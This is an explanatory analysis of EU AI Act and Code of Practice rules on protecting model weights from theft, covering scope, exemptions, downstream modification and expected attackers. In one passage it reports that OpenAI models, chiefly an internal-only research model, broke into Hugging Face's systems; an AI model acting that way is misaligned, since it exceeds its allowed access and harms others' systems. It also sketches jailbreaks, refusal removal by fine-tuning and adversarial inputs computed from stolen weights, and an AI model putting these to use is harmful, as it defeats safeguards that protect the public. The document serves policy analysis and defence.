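# Protecting model weights under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

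## What does EU law require of companies that hold the weights of powerful AI models?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter covers protection against theft and concerns only the developers of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, has published the text online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

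Commitment 6 of that chapter requires signatories to secure their models and the machines that hold them. The underlying legal duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which binds every company that places such a model on the EU market, whether or not it is a signatory.

### What a thief gains

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Training software adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data, and almost everything the model can do depends on their final values. They are stored in ordinary computer files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who obtains the files and has enough computing hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

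Developers of most leading commercial models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Many safeguards depend on this arrangement. Measure 5.1 of the Code gives examples of safeguards that signatories can use, such as monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, or opening access in stages, starting with vetted users.

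A user of the developer's service may find wording that gets around the model's refusals (a "jailbreak"), but the request still passes through the developer's systems, where staff can spot the pattern, close the account and tighten the filter. A competitor can also use the service to imitate the model by collecting a large number of its answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The competitor has to pay for that training and usually ends up with an approximation, and the developer can sometimes detect and block the traffic.

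A thief who copies a model's weights has the same model as the developer and can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the requests. The developer's filters are separate software on its own servers, so they do not protect the stolen copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can undo much of it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

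A developer cannot get a stolen copy of the weights back. When a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Those steps affect the developer's service and its customers, but not the stolen files, which the thief can duplicate or post on the internet. In practice, the thief is limited mainly by hardware. The largest models need racks of expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so stolen weights are worth most to organisations that own such chips or can rent them.

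### Which models the duty covers

The AI Act's security duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk, which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

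A model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A good data-centre chip from 2023 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 of these operations a second in practice, so one chip would take about 800 years to reach the threshold and 10,000 chips would take about a month.

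The threshold measures the computation that went into a model, which is only loosely tied to how dangerous the model is, so a provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the market) may contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite that computation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter expected the category to stay small. They wrote for about 5 to 15 providers, and named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical models of mid-2025. They also warned that a fixed threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

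Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies established outside the EU, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the provider must give a model the same protection whether it sells the model on its own or builds it into a product.

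EU law exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes clear that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. A developer that builds a systemic-risk model into a system for its own staff therefore cannot use the exemption to avoid the security duty.

### "Adequate" protection

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The last duty, in Article 55(1)(d), is the entire binding rule on security. It does not mention weights, list the attackers to defend against, or set minimum measures.

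Recital 115 of the AI Act contains some of the missing detail. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Under Recital 115, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access, theft of the model and "circumvention of safety measures". The last phrase is broad enough to include jailbreaks, which the Code covers separately under its commitment on safety mitigations.

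The recital also contains the first mention of weights by name, listing them with algorithms, servers and data sets as things a provider could secure. It suggests doing so through operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and digital and physical access controls. Physical controls belong on the list because someone who can remove a drive from a server doesn't need to get through a firewall. Accidental leaks also belong in the recital because an employee who uploads the weights to the wrong place does the same damage as a thief.

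Under the Act, protection should cover the model's entire life only "if appropriate", and the measures should suit the circumstances and the risks involved. A company could not tell from the Act alone whether its security had to withstand a lone hacker or a foreign intelligence service. It would have to argue for its own reading of "adequate" protection and wait to see whether the Commission agreed.

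### What signing the Code changes

The Code is meant to reduce that uncertainty, and signing it is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

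The AI Act grants a "presumption of conformity" to companies that follow harmonised standards, which means regulators assume that they comply with the Act. Following the Code does not bring this presumption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act last July, states in recital 41 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. In the month the Code appeared, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, had wrongly described the presumption as the incentive to sign.

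Signing the Code is therefore evidence of compliance, but not conclusive proof. A signatory under investigation can point to the measures it took under the Code, and under the same recital, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission can still find that the company's protection did not meet the requirements of Article 55. A company that has not signed may satisfy the law with different measures, provided it can defend them.

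The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a type of binding legal decision. CSET had expected such an act to follow. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in the Act and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. The Code therefore remains voluntary, though it may still influence companies that do not sign it. CSET argued that the Code shows how much rigour the Commission is likely to expect of any provider. That argument still holds after the amendment, and a non-signatory with visibly weaker security can expect questions about it.

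### The tie to acceptable risk

In Commitment 6, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle, including development before release. The word "adequate" comes from the Act, but Article 55 gives no test of adequacy. Commitment 6 adds one by requiring protection good enough to keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable under Commitment 4.

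Under Commitment 4, a signatory must determine whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and applies a safety margin to allow for error. The signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safety or security measures, and repeat the assessment.

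A developer whose model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon may filter out such requests and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. That conclusion assumes that nobody else has the weights, because anyone who does could run the model without the filter. The Code accounts for this problem by requiring the safety margin to allow for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Signatories must also compare a model's risks with all mitigations in place against its risks when testers have elicited its full capabilities. The difference roughly indicates how much risk a theft would add. If the difference is small because the model could do little harm in anyone's hands, the case for expensive security is weaker.

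Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk to accept, as CSET observed, and this is the Code's weak point. They must decide in advance, however, so they cannot quietly raise that level as a launch date approaches. The Code limits their freedom further on security. Each signatory must specify which attackers its protections are meant to stop, in a statement called the Security Goal, and must achieve the results prescribed in Appendix 4 to the chapter.

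Signatories report these decisions in two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) describes how a signatory manages systemic risk across all its models, including the tiers and the protections it plans for each tier. The Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) gives the case for one model, including its Security Goal and the security measures in place.

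### When the duties apply

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, when all duties on general-purpose models began to apply, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to reach the required standard. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

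A provider that released a model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the Act. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 must meet the Act's requirements from the day of release.

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed none of these dates. It did not amend Article 55, the start date for general-purpose models in Article 113(b) or the transition for older models in Article 111(3). News of a "delayed" AI Act led to some misunderstanding. The delay concerns high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain uses of AI in areas such as biometric identification, and AI components in regulated products. The rules for these systems now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. On 31 July the Commission confirmed that it would begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on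 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Omnibus inserted Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office new powers to inspect and penalise. By their wording, these articles cover certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The Commission's authority over the models themselves, and so over the security of their weights, comes from provisions that were already in the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, correctly reports that the duties on general-purpose models continue unchanged, but presents the new articles as powers over model providers.

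## Which models must be protected, and what changes when weights are published or fine-tuned?

Commitment 6 applies to a systemic-risk model "along the entire model lifecycle", which begins in training and can continue for years after the company stops selling the model. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires signatories to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download).

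### Models in training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from its large pre-training run, in which it acquires general abilities from a very large body of data. Smaller experimental runs before that are excluded. The same lifecycle includes anything the developer later does to the model, such as fine-tuning it or updating it after launch. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

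Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint from the first days of training is worth little to a thief, but one from the last week can be almost as capable as the finished model and has usually not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may phase in its protections as the model becomes more capable, so it can guard early checkpoints more lightly than late ones.

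A developer must work out whether it has a systemic-risk model before training ends. The European Commission expects it to estimate the training computation before the large run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The developer may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but its obligations continue unless the Commission agrees. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this argument because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

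### Models that never go on sale

Developers also deploy some models internally, which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. The paper names automated AI research as one of the most consequential uses. Internally deployed models can be stronger than anything the company sells, which makes their weights attractive to thieves. However, the AI Act mostly regulates models that a company places on the market.

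The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Starting from this incident, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that companies cannot assume the Act leaves a model alone just because it stays in-house. Andrš says this matters most for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since companies often do that work internally.

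The European Commission's guidelines give the argument some support. They treat in-house use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are "essential" to what the company supplies to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that filters the traffic of a public chatbot would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether a model that only helps researchers design the next chatbot is "essential" to a product. The Act's exemption for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models, but that rule appears in the recitals, which cannot create legal duties by themselves.

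*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1), the provision on whom the Act binds, that would bring in-house models within its scope. It also considers objections, particularly those based on Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. An AI company could describe much of its internal work that way, but using a model to build its next commercial product also serves a commercial purpose, so the word "sole" should make the exception unavailable in many cases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Pistillo argues that these exclusions can be read as complementing Article 2(1) without depriving it of effect.

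Signatories have less room for this debate. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with the "development" and "use" of a model, as well as its sale, only if the risks are acceptable, and Commitment 6 ties security to the same test. A signatory that runs a powerful model in-house should therefore protect its weights even if it doubts that the Act applies. But the AI Office may know little about that protection, because signatories must send it a Model Report only when they place a model on the market.

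### Retired and leaked models

After a company withdraws a model from sale, it still has the weights, and a thief could still run them. The duty to protect them continues until the company securely deletes them. Deletion is only effective if it includes backups, old checkpoints and copies on rented servers. Anthropic, however, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its duty to protect those weights will end only if it publishes them or a better open-weight model triggers the exemption.

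Publication also ends the duty, but Commitment 6 does not specify who must publish the weights. If a thief posted a signatory's weights on a public file-sharing network, as someone did with Meta's first Llama model in 2023, anyone could download them. On a literal reading, the signatory would then no longer have a duty to protect them from theft.

The practical argument for that reading is that guarding the original files achieves little once thousands of strangers have copies. The argument against it is that Commitment 6 exists to prevent "unauthorised releases", and a company should not be freed from a promise because it failed to keep it. The choice of reading may make little difference for the leaked weights, because the signatory can still face questions about its security on the day of the theft. If a thief keeps the files or sells them to one buyer, however, the weights have not been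 made publicly available, and the signatory must go on protecting its copy from further theft.

A public leak could have a larger effect on other companies. The exemption for inferior models depends on whether an open-weight model's parameters "are publicly available for download", and again the owner need not have consented. If the leaked model were better than every deliberately published model, signatories with weaker models could claim the exemption because of a crime against a competitor. Adding "with the provider's consent" to both rules would close the loophole.

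### The exemption for inferior models

The exemption exists because stealing a model adds little danger when anyone who wants a capable model without the developer's safeguards can already download a better one for free. To qualify, a signatory has to identify a single open-weight model that is better than its own. It cannot combine the mathematical skill of one model with the coding skill of another. The open-weight model can come from any company in any country, whether or not that company has signed the Code.

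Commitment 6 doesn't specify a benchmark or a margin for the comparison. If the two models have similar capabilities, or are good at different things, the result depends on which tests the signatory chooses.

In January 2025, before the Code existed, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, along with test results comparing R1 with two closed OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. The tests included AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

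| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | Closed | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Closed | 9.3% | 49.9% |

On these figures, o1 was not inferior to R1. It trailed by less than a point in mathematics and led by four points in science, which is more relevant to the risk of biological or chemical weapons. GPT-4o was far behind on both tests, and its scores alone suggest it would qualify for the exemption. But GPT-4o could also process images and speech, while R1 worked only with text, so whether GPT-4o's capabilities were "inferior" depends on whether those abilities count.

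The exemption reaches more models as open-weight models improve. Suppose a signatory has three closed models that score 70, 55 and 40 on a broad test of ability, and the best open-weight model scores 50. Only the signatory's weakest model is exempt. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 60, the signatory's middle model becomes exempt too. An open-weight release at 72 would exempt all three, and Commitment 6 would not apply to the signatory again until it had a better model in training. Models rarely lose the exemption, because developers cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

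The number of systemic-risk models is also growing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. He also reported that the Commission had not committed to raising it, despite calls from experts and EU governments. Because the threshold dates from 2023, many models that pass it will be well behind the best open-weight models. They will count as systemic-risk models under the Act, but the exemption frees them from the Code's security commitment.

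These companies might also try to leave the systemic-risk category. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise over time. But a provider that contests its classification needs the Commission's agreement, whereas a signatory that relies on the exemption in Commitment 6 decides for itself whether it qualifies.

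### Sensible proportionality or a gap?

Good security is expensive and slows researchers down, and a company with a mid-ranking model gains little from it if criminals can already download a stronger model. The AI Act requires protection throughout a model's lifecycle only "if appropriate". The systemic risk from a theft is the harm it enables beyond what people could already do, which is close to zero for a model that is worse than an open-weight model in every respect. The exemption also spares smaller developers an expense that the largest companies can bear more easily.

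The argument is weaker for models with uneven abilities. An open-weight developer may have filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, which is one of the safety measures the Code suggests. Its model could then beat a closed model on nearly every public benchmark and still contain less information about pathogens. A signatory that compared average scores would treat the closed model as exempt, even though a thief interested in pathogens would want that model.

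Stolen weights can also help an attacker target the company's live service. The attacker can use the weights to compute inputs that will get past the model's refusals, test them in private, and then use them on the public version. An unrelated open-weight model, however capable, is a less reliable guide to that model's weaknesses.

The exemption could also leave a company unprepared if it has only exempt models this year and a leading model next year. The duty would return during the new model's training, but secure data centres, staff vetting and access controls take a long time to put in place. Commitment 6 would not require the company to keep its defences up in the meantime, though a well-run company would.

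The Code is stricter when a signatory compares models to reduce its risk assessment than when it does so to drop security measures. A signatory that claims its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model must meet the criteria in Appendix 2 and justify the claim in its Model Report. Measure 7.3, which lists what that report must contain, has no matching requirement for a signatory that claims its model is inferior.

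The seriousness of the gap depends largely on how signatories read the word "capabilities" in the text, which compares the model's capabilities with those of an open-weight model. If a signatory claims the exemption only when its model is behind in every capability that matters for systemic risk, most of the danger disappears, apart from the attacks on live services. An average score is not enough to justify the claim. The exemption removes Commitment 6 but not the duty in Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, so the Commission could still find a signatory's protection inadequate if the signatory used the exemption carelessly.

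### Publishing weights on purpose

The AI Act relieves developers of some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They do not have to prepare certain technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. According to the European Commission, none of this relief applies to systemic-risk models. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the models' risks whether or not they publish the weights.

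A company must protect a model's weights until the day it publishes them, unless the model is already inferior to another open-weight model. For example, a company that plans to publish in June must still protect the weights in May. Its safety tests may not be finished by then, and the results could lead it to delay or cancel the release, which would no longer keep the weights out of others' hands if they had already been stolen.

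Once a model's weights are published, Commitment 6 has nothing left to protect, so the developer has to rely on the risk decision under Measure 4.2 as the developer of a closed model relies on security. Published weights, like stolen ones, cannot be recalled. Before publishing, the developer therefore has to be confident that the model's risk will stay acceptable for years, even when new tools or methods make it more useful to criminals.

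A developer that publishes its weights also has fewer safeguards available. Measure 5.1 requires safety measures that are robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, including against "fine-tuning attacks". Server-side filters and refusal training work no better on a downloaded copy than on a stolen one. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more robust, because a user would have to find that material and train the model on it again. Measure 5.1 also suggests not publishing the weights at first. A developer can sell access through its own service for some months, watch how people misuse the model, and publish the weights once it understands the risks better.

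Open-weight developers rarely publish every version of a model. They may keep back earlier checkpoints, or a version with extra training in finding software flaws that they considered too dangerous to release. Commitment 6 is better read as still covering these unpublished versions, because each has its own weights, which people do not get by downloading the published ones. A signatory could argue that publishing one version counts as publishing "the model", since the Commission treats all versions that a developer makes from one pre-training run as the same model.

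If signatories apply the rule version by version, the results are reasonable. A checkpoint weaker than the published version falls under the exemption for inferior models. An unreleased version stronger than anything public, which is the one a thief would want, stays under Commitment 6.

### When another company modifies the model

Much of the AI industry adapts models trained by others. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible for the adapted models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which are meant to fill this gap, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original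 model.

Suppose the original model has 500 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the original training took about 3 × 10^25 operations. The modifier's threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the whole model on more than 3 trillion further tokens.

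The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would work the same way for models of every size. Training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones.

If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the usual threshold for a systemic-risk model with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This produces an odd result for mid-sized modifications.

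| Computation used to modify a 3 × 10^25 model | Share of original | Provider if it knows the original figure? | Provider if it cannot know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 0.7% | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

A modifier that uses 5 × 10^24 operations can avoid a provider's duties by finding out how the original developer trained the model. This gives modifiers a reason to ask, and the fallback keeps them from benefiting if they don't.

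A modifier whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, assessing the risks and providing adequate cybersecurity. For documentation and copyright, the guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its own changes. Security is hard to divide this way, because a thief who copies the modified weights gets both the original model's abilities and the new ones.

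The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It makes those who carry out large modifications responsible because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning, and allow for them before releasing a model.

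Computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning the 500-billion-weight model on a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 3 × 10^18 operations, about three million times less than the threshold, and can be enough to remove many refusals. Fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen set of laboratory data could make a model more helpful with pathogens using similarly little computation. The one-third test is only "indicative", so the Commission could still try to hold such a modifier responsible for a significant change in systemic risk. But it would have to show that the change was significant, and a company that stayed far below one third would have good grounds to object.

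The guidelines may change, since the Commission has said it will review them as technology and the market develop. If the 10^25 threshold changes, so will the fallback, which the guidelines define as a third of the threshold. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, says guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules were published on 18 July 2026. The Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, so the later year is probably a mistake, but it could refer to a revised version.

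### Who guards the modified weights

If a company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on its own machines, only that company can protect the result, because the original developer does not hold the new weights and may not know they exist. A modifier that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations on the model in the example, and then sells access to the result in the EU, is a provider and must protect the weights under Article 55. If the modifier has signed the Code, the exemption in Commitment 6 will rarely apply, because few companies would spend that much on training and end up with a model inferior to the one they downloaded.

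A modifier that uses 5 × 10^24 operations, and knows the original model's training compute, normally has no such duty. Its model could still be considerably more capable than the open-weight original and any other model the public can download. Under the one-third test, nobody would then have a duty under Article 55 to protect those weights from theft. This is a clearer gap than the exemption for inferior models, because a thief would gain something the public does not already have.

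When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, it usually uploads examples to the developer's service, and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The customer can use the modified model but never receives the new weights. In a footnote on who counts as the modifier, the European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor, and gives this kind of fine-tuning as an example. If the developer counts as the modifier, the new version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and a developer that has signed the Code must protect it under Commitment 6. This also makes practical sense, because the customer has no access to the servers and can protect only its own account and training examples.

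The situation is less clear when a developer gives the weights of a closed model to someone else. A bank or government agency may insist on running the model in its own data centre, and cloud companies host other developers' models for their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, both offer Anthropic's Claude models. Under the guidelines, copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure or offering it through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. The developer remains the provider, and the customer or host does not become one just by storing and running the weights.

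Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect "their models and their physical infrastructure". The copy in the bank's data centre is still the signatory's model, but the bank owns the building and the servers. The better reading is that the signatory's duty continues after the handover, although a signatory could argue that it ends there. A licensed copy is neither publicly available nor deleted, and a theft from the bank creates the same systemic risk as a theft from the developer. In practice, the signatory has to secure the copy through contract terms and technical measures. It can require the host to meet set security standards, reserve a right to inspect, and encrypt the weights before delivery so that only approved hardware can run them. If a customer refuses such terms, the signatory has to account for the weaker protection when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

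Responsibility can also move to the customer. A developer outside the EU may clearly exclude the use of its model on the EU market. If a customer still builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission considers the customer to be the model's provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the customer must then protect weights it did not train, without help from the developer, which never agreed to meet EU rules.

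## Which attackers must the protections be able to stop?

A signatory's Security Goal names the attackers its security is meant to stop. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, the signatory must consider at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

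Measure 6.2 then requires security that meets the goal. The company both writes the goal and pays for the security, and a more ambitious goal costs more to meet. A few words in Measure 6.1 determine how much freedom the company has to set a modest one.

### The required minimum

The Code's glossary defines "including" more strictly than ordinary English does. The items that follow the word are "the minimum required", and other items may belong with them. Every signatory must therefore plan for both outside attackers and insiders, however modest its model, unless it is exempt from all of Commitment 6 because a better open-weight model exists. Measure 6.1 has no lighter version for small companies, although the Code's recitals favour simpler compliance for them.

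The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors that meet all of these conditions:

- They are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- They spend several months on the specific operation, with a total budget of up to EUR 1 million.
- They already have major cyberattack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target organisation.

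Ten people working for six months provide five person-years of labour. If each costs EUR 100,000 a year, wages take half the budget and leave EUR 500,000 for tools, bribes or knowledge of secret software flaws. The attackers can also use infrastructure they already have, such as malware and networks of hijacked computers, because the budget covers only the operation itself. The definition fits a competent criminal gang or a team of hired hackers. It excludes a ransomware group that invests several million euros in one target, a large company that spends more than this budget to spy on a rival, and any state.

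The glossary compares the attackers with human professionals and doesn't mention AI tools, which professionals now use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes significant advances in finding software flaws, exploiting them and automating attacks with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. If the ten professionals are assumed to use current tools, the minimum rises as those tools improve, without any change to the Code. This fits the Code's recital on interpretation, under which the chapter should be read in a way that keeps it effective as AI develops, though a signatory could argue that the comparison is with ten unaided people.

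Insider threats are hostile acts by people or AI models that already have access to sensitive resources, along with accidental leaks. If an outside gang bribes an engineer partway through its operation, the engineer's help counts as an insider threat. The company must protect against both outsiders and insiders, so its plans have to cover this case.

### Who else is "expected"?

A Security Goal can cover states only as "other expected threat actors", a phrase that also covers better-funded criminals and corporate spies. The glossary does not define "expected", so it is unclear whose expectation counts and how likely an attack has to be.

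Signatories have agreed to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This supports an objective test, under which the goal must cover the attackers a well-informed developer would expect. A signatory might argue that it has to list only the attackers it expects itself, since Measure 6.1 leaves the drafting to it. But a company could then shorten its list by not investigating which attackers to expect.

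It is harder to settle how likely an attack must be. Measure 6.1 uses the word "expected", whereas Measure 4.2 uses "reasonably foreseeable" for risks that may soon become unacceptable. The difference suggests that an attack has to be likely, not just conceivable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a broader test in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security against the "strongest plausible threat actors" that are not bound by a credible safety regime. An attack by an intelligence service can be plausible long before a company has evidence that one is likely. The Code's precautionary principle favours including such an attacker when the evidence is incomplete, but its proportionality principle favours leaving out attackers whose success would add little risk.

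Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has quoted a passage from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that relies on this second idea. That version put state programmes that specifically target Anthropic out of scope, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. This reasoning fits Commitment 6's aim of keeping systemic risk acceptable. It fits the word "expected" less well, because a company can expect an attack by someone who would gain little from it. A state could also pass the stolen weights to people who would gain much more.

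A company can use the value of its weights to estimate who is likely to attack. Suppose a rival would gain EUR 100 million from the weights, and an attempt to steal them would cost EUR 10 million and have a one-in-five chance of success. The expected gain is EUR 20 million, twice the cost, ignoring the risk of prison. The company should then expect attackers with budgets of EUR 10 million, ten times the amount in the Code's definition.

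The signatory's other documents also limit which attackers it can claim not to expect. In its Framework, it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest systemic risk tier it has reached so far. If it forecasts such a model for next spring, it has to consider who will want to steal the model then. It may also draw on scenarios like those in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In one scenario, a leading state steals a model and uses it to speed up AI research for malicious purposes. If the signatory adopts this scenario but leaves states out of its Security Goal, it will have to explain why it is analysing a theft it does not expect.

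"Expected" is best read as covering any attacker that a well-informed developer would consider likely to try, given its own forecasts. Under this reading, a developer of leading models could hardly avoid discussing states as possible attackers. The AI Office could confirm or reject this reading in guidance, which the signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the chapter.

However, Measure 6.1 gives companies a reason not to be candid about which attackers they expect. A company that admits it expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service must include that service in its security goal, and it breaks its commitment if its security can't stop the attack. A company with the same defences complies on paper if it claims not to expect the attack.

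### Why the Code starts from attackers

Appendix 4 of the Code also lists measures such as encryption and background checks. Measure 6.2 requires them, but again introduces them with "including", so they too are only a minimum. A company that has completed the whole list must do more if that is not enough to meet its Security Goal.

A checklist alone would miss some attacks. For example, Appendix 4 lists regular software updates, which close known security holes, but an attacker who has tampered with a supplier's update gets in because the company installs it. A company that asks what ten professionals would try next is more likely to notice this route. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Security Goal as a way to help assess whether security measures are adequate. The research organisation RAND, whose grades of attackers are widely used in this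 field, also approaches the protection of weights by asking who might want to steal them.

However, outsiders find it harder to check whether a company has met such a goal. An inspector can quickly establish whether a drive is encrypted, but cannot observe whether the company would withstand six months of attacks by a skilled team. A year without a known theft proves little, because attackers may not have tried or a theft may have gone unnoticed.

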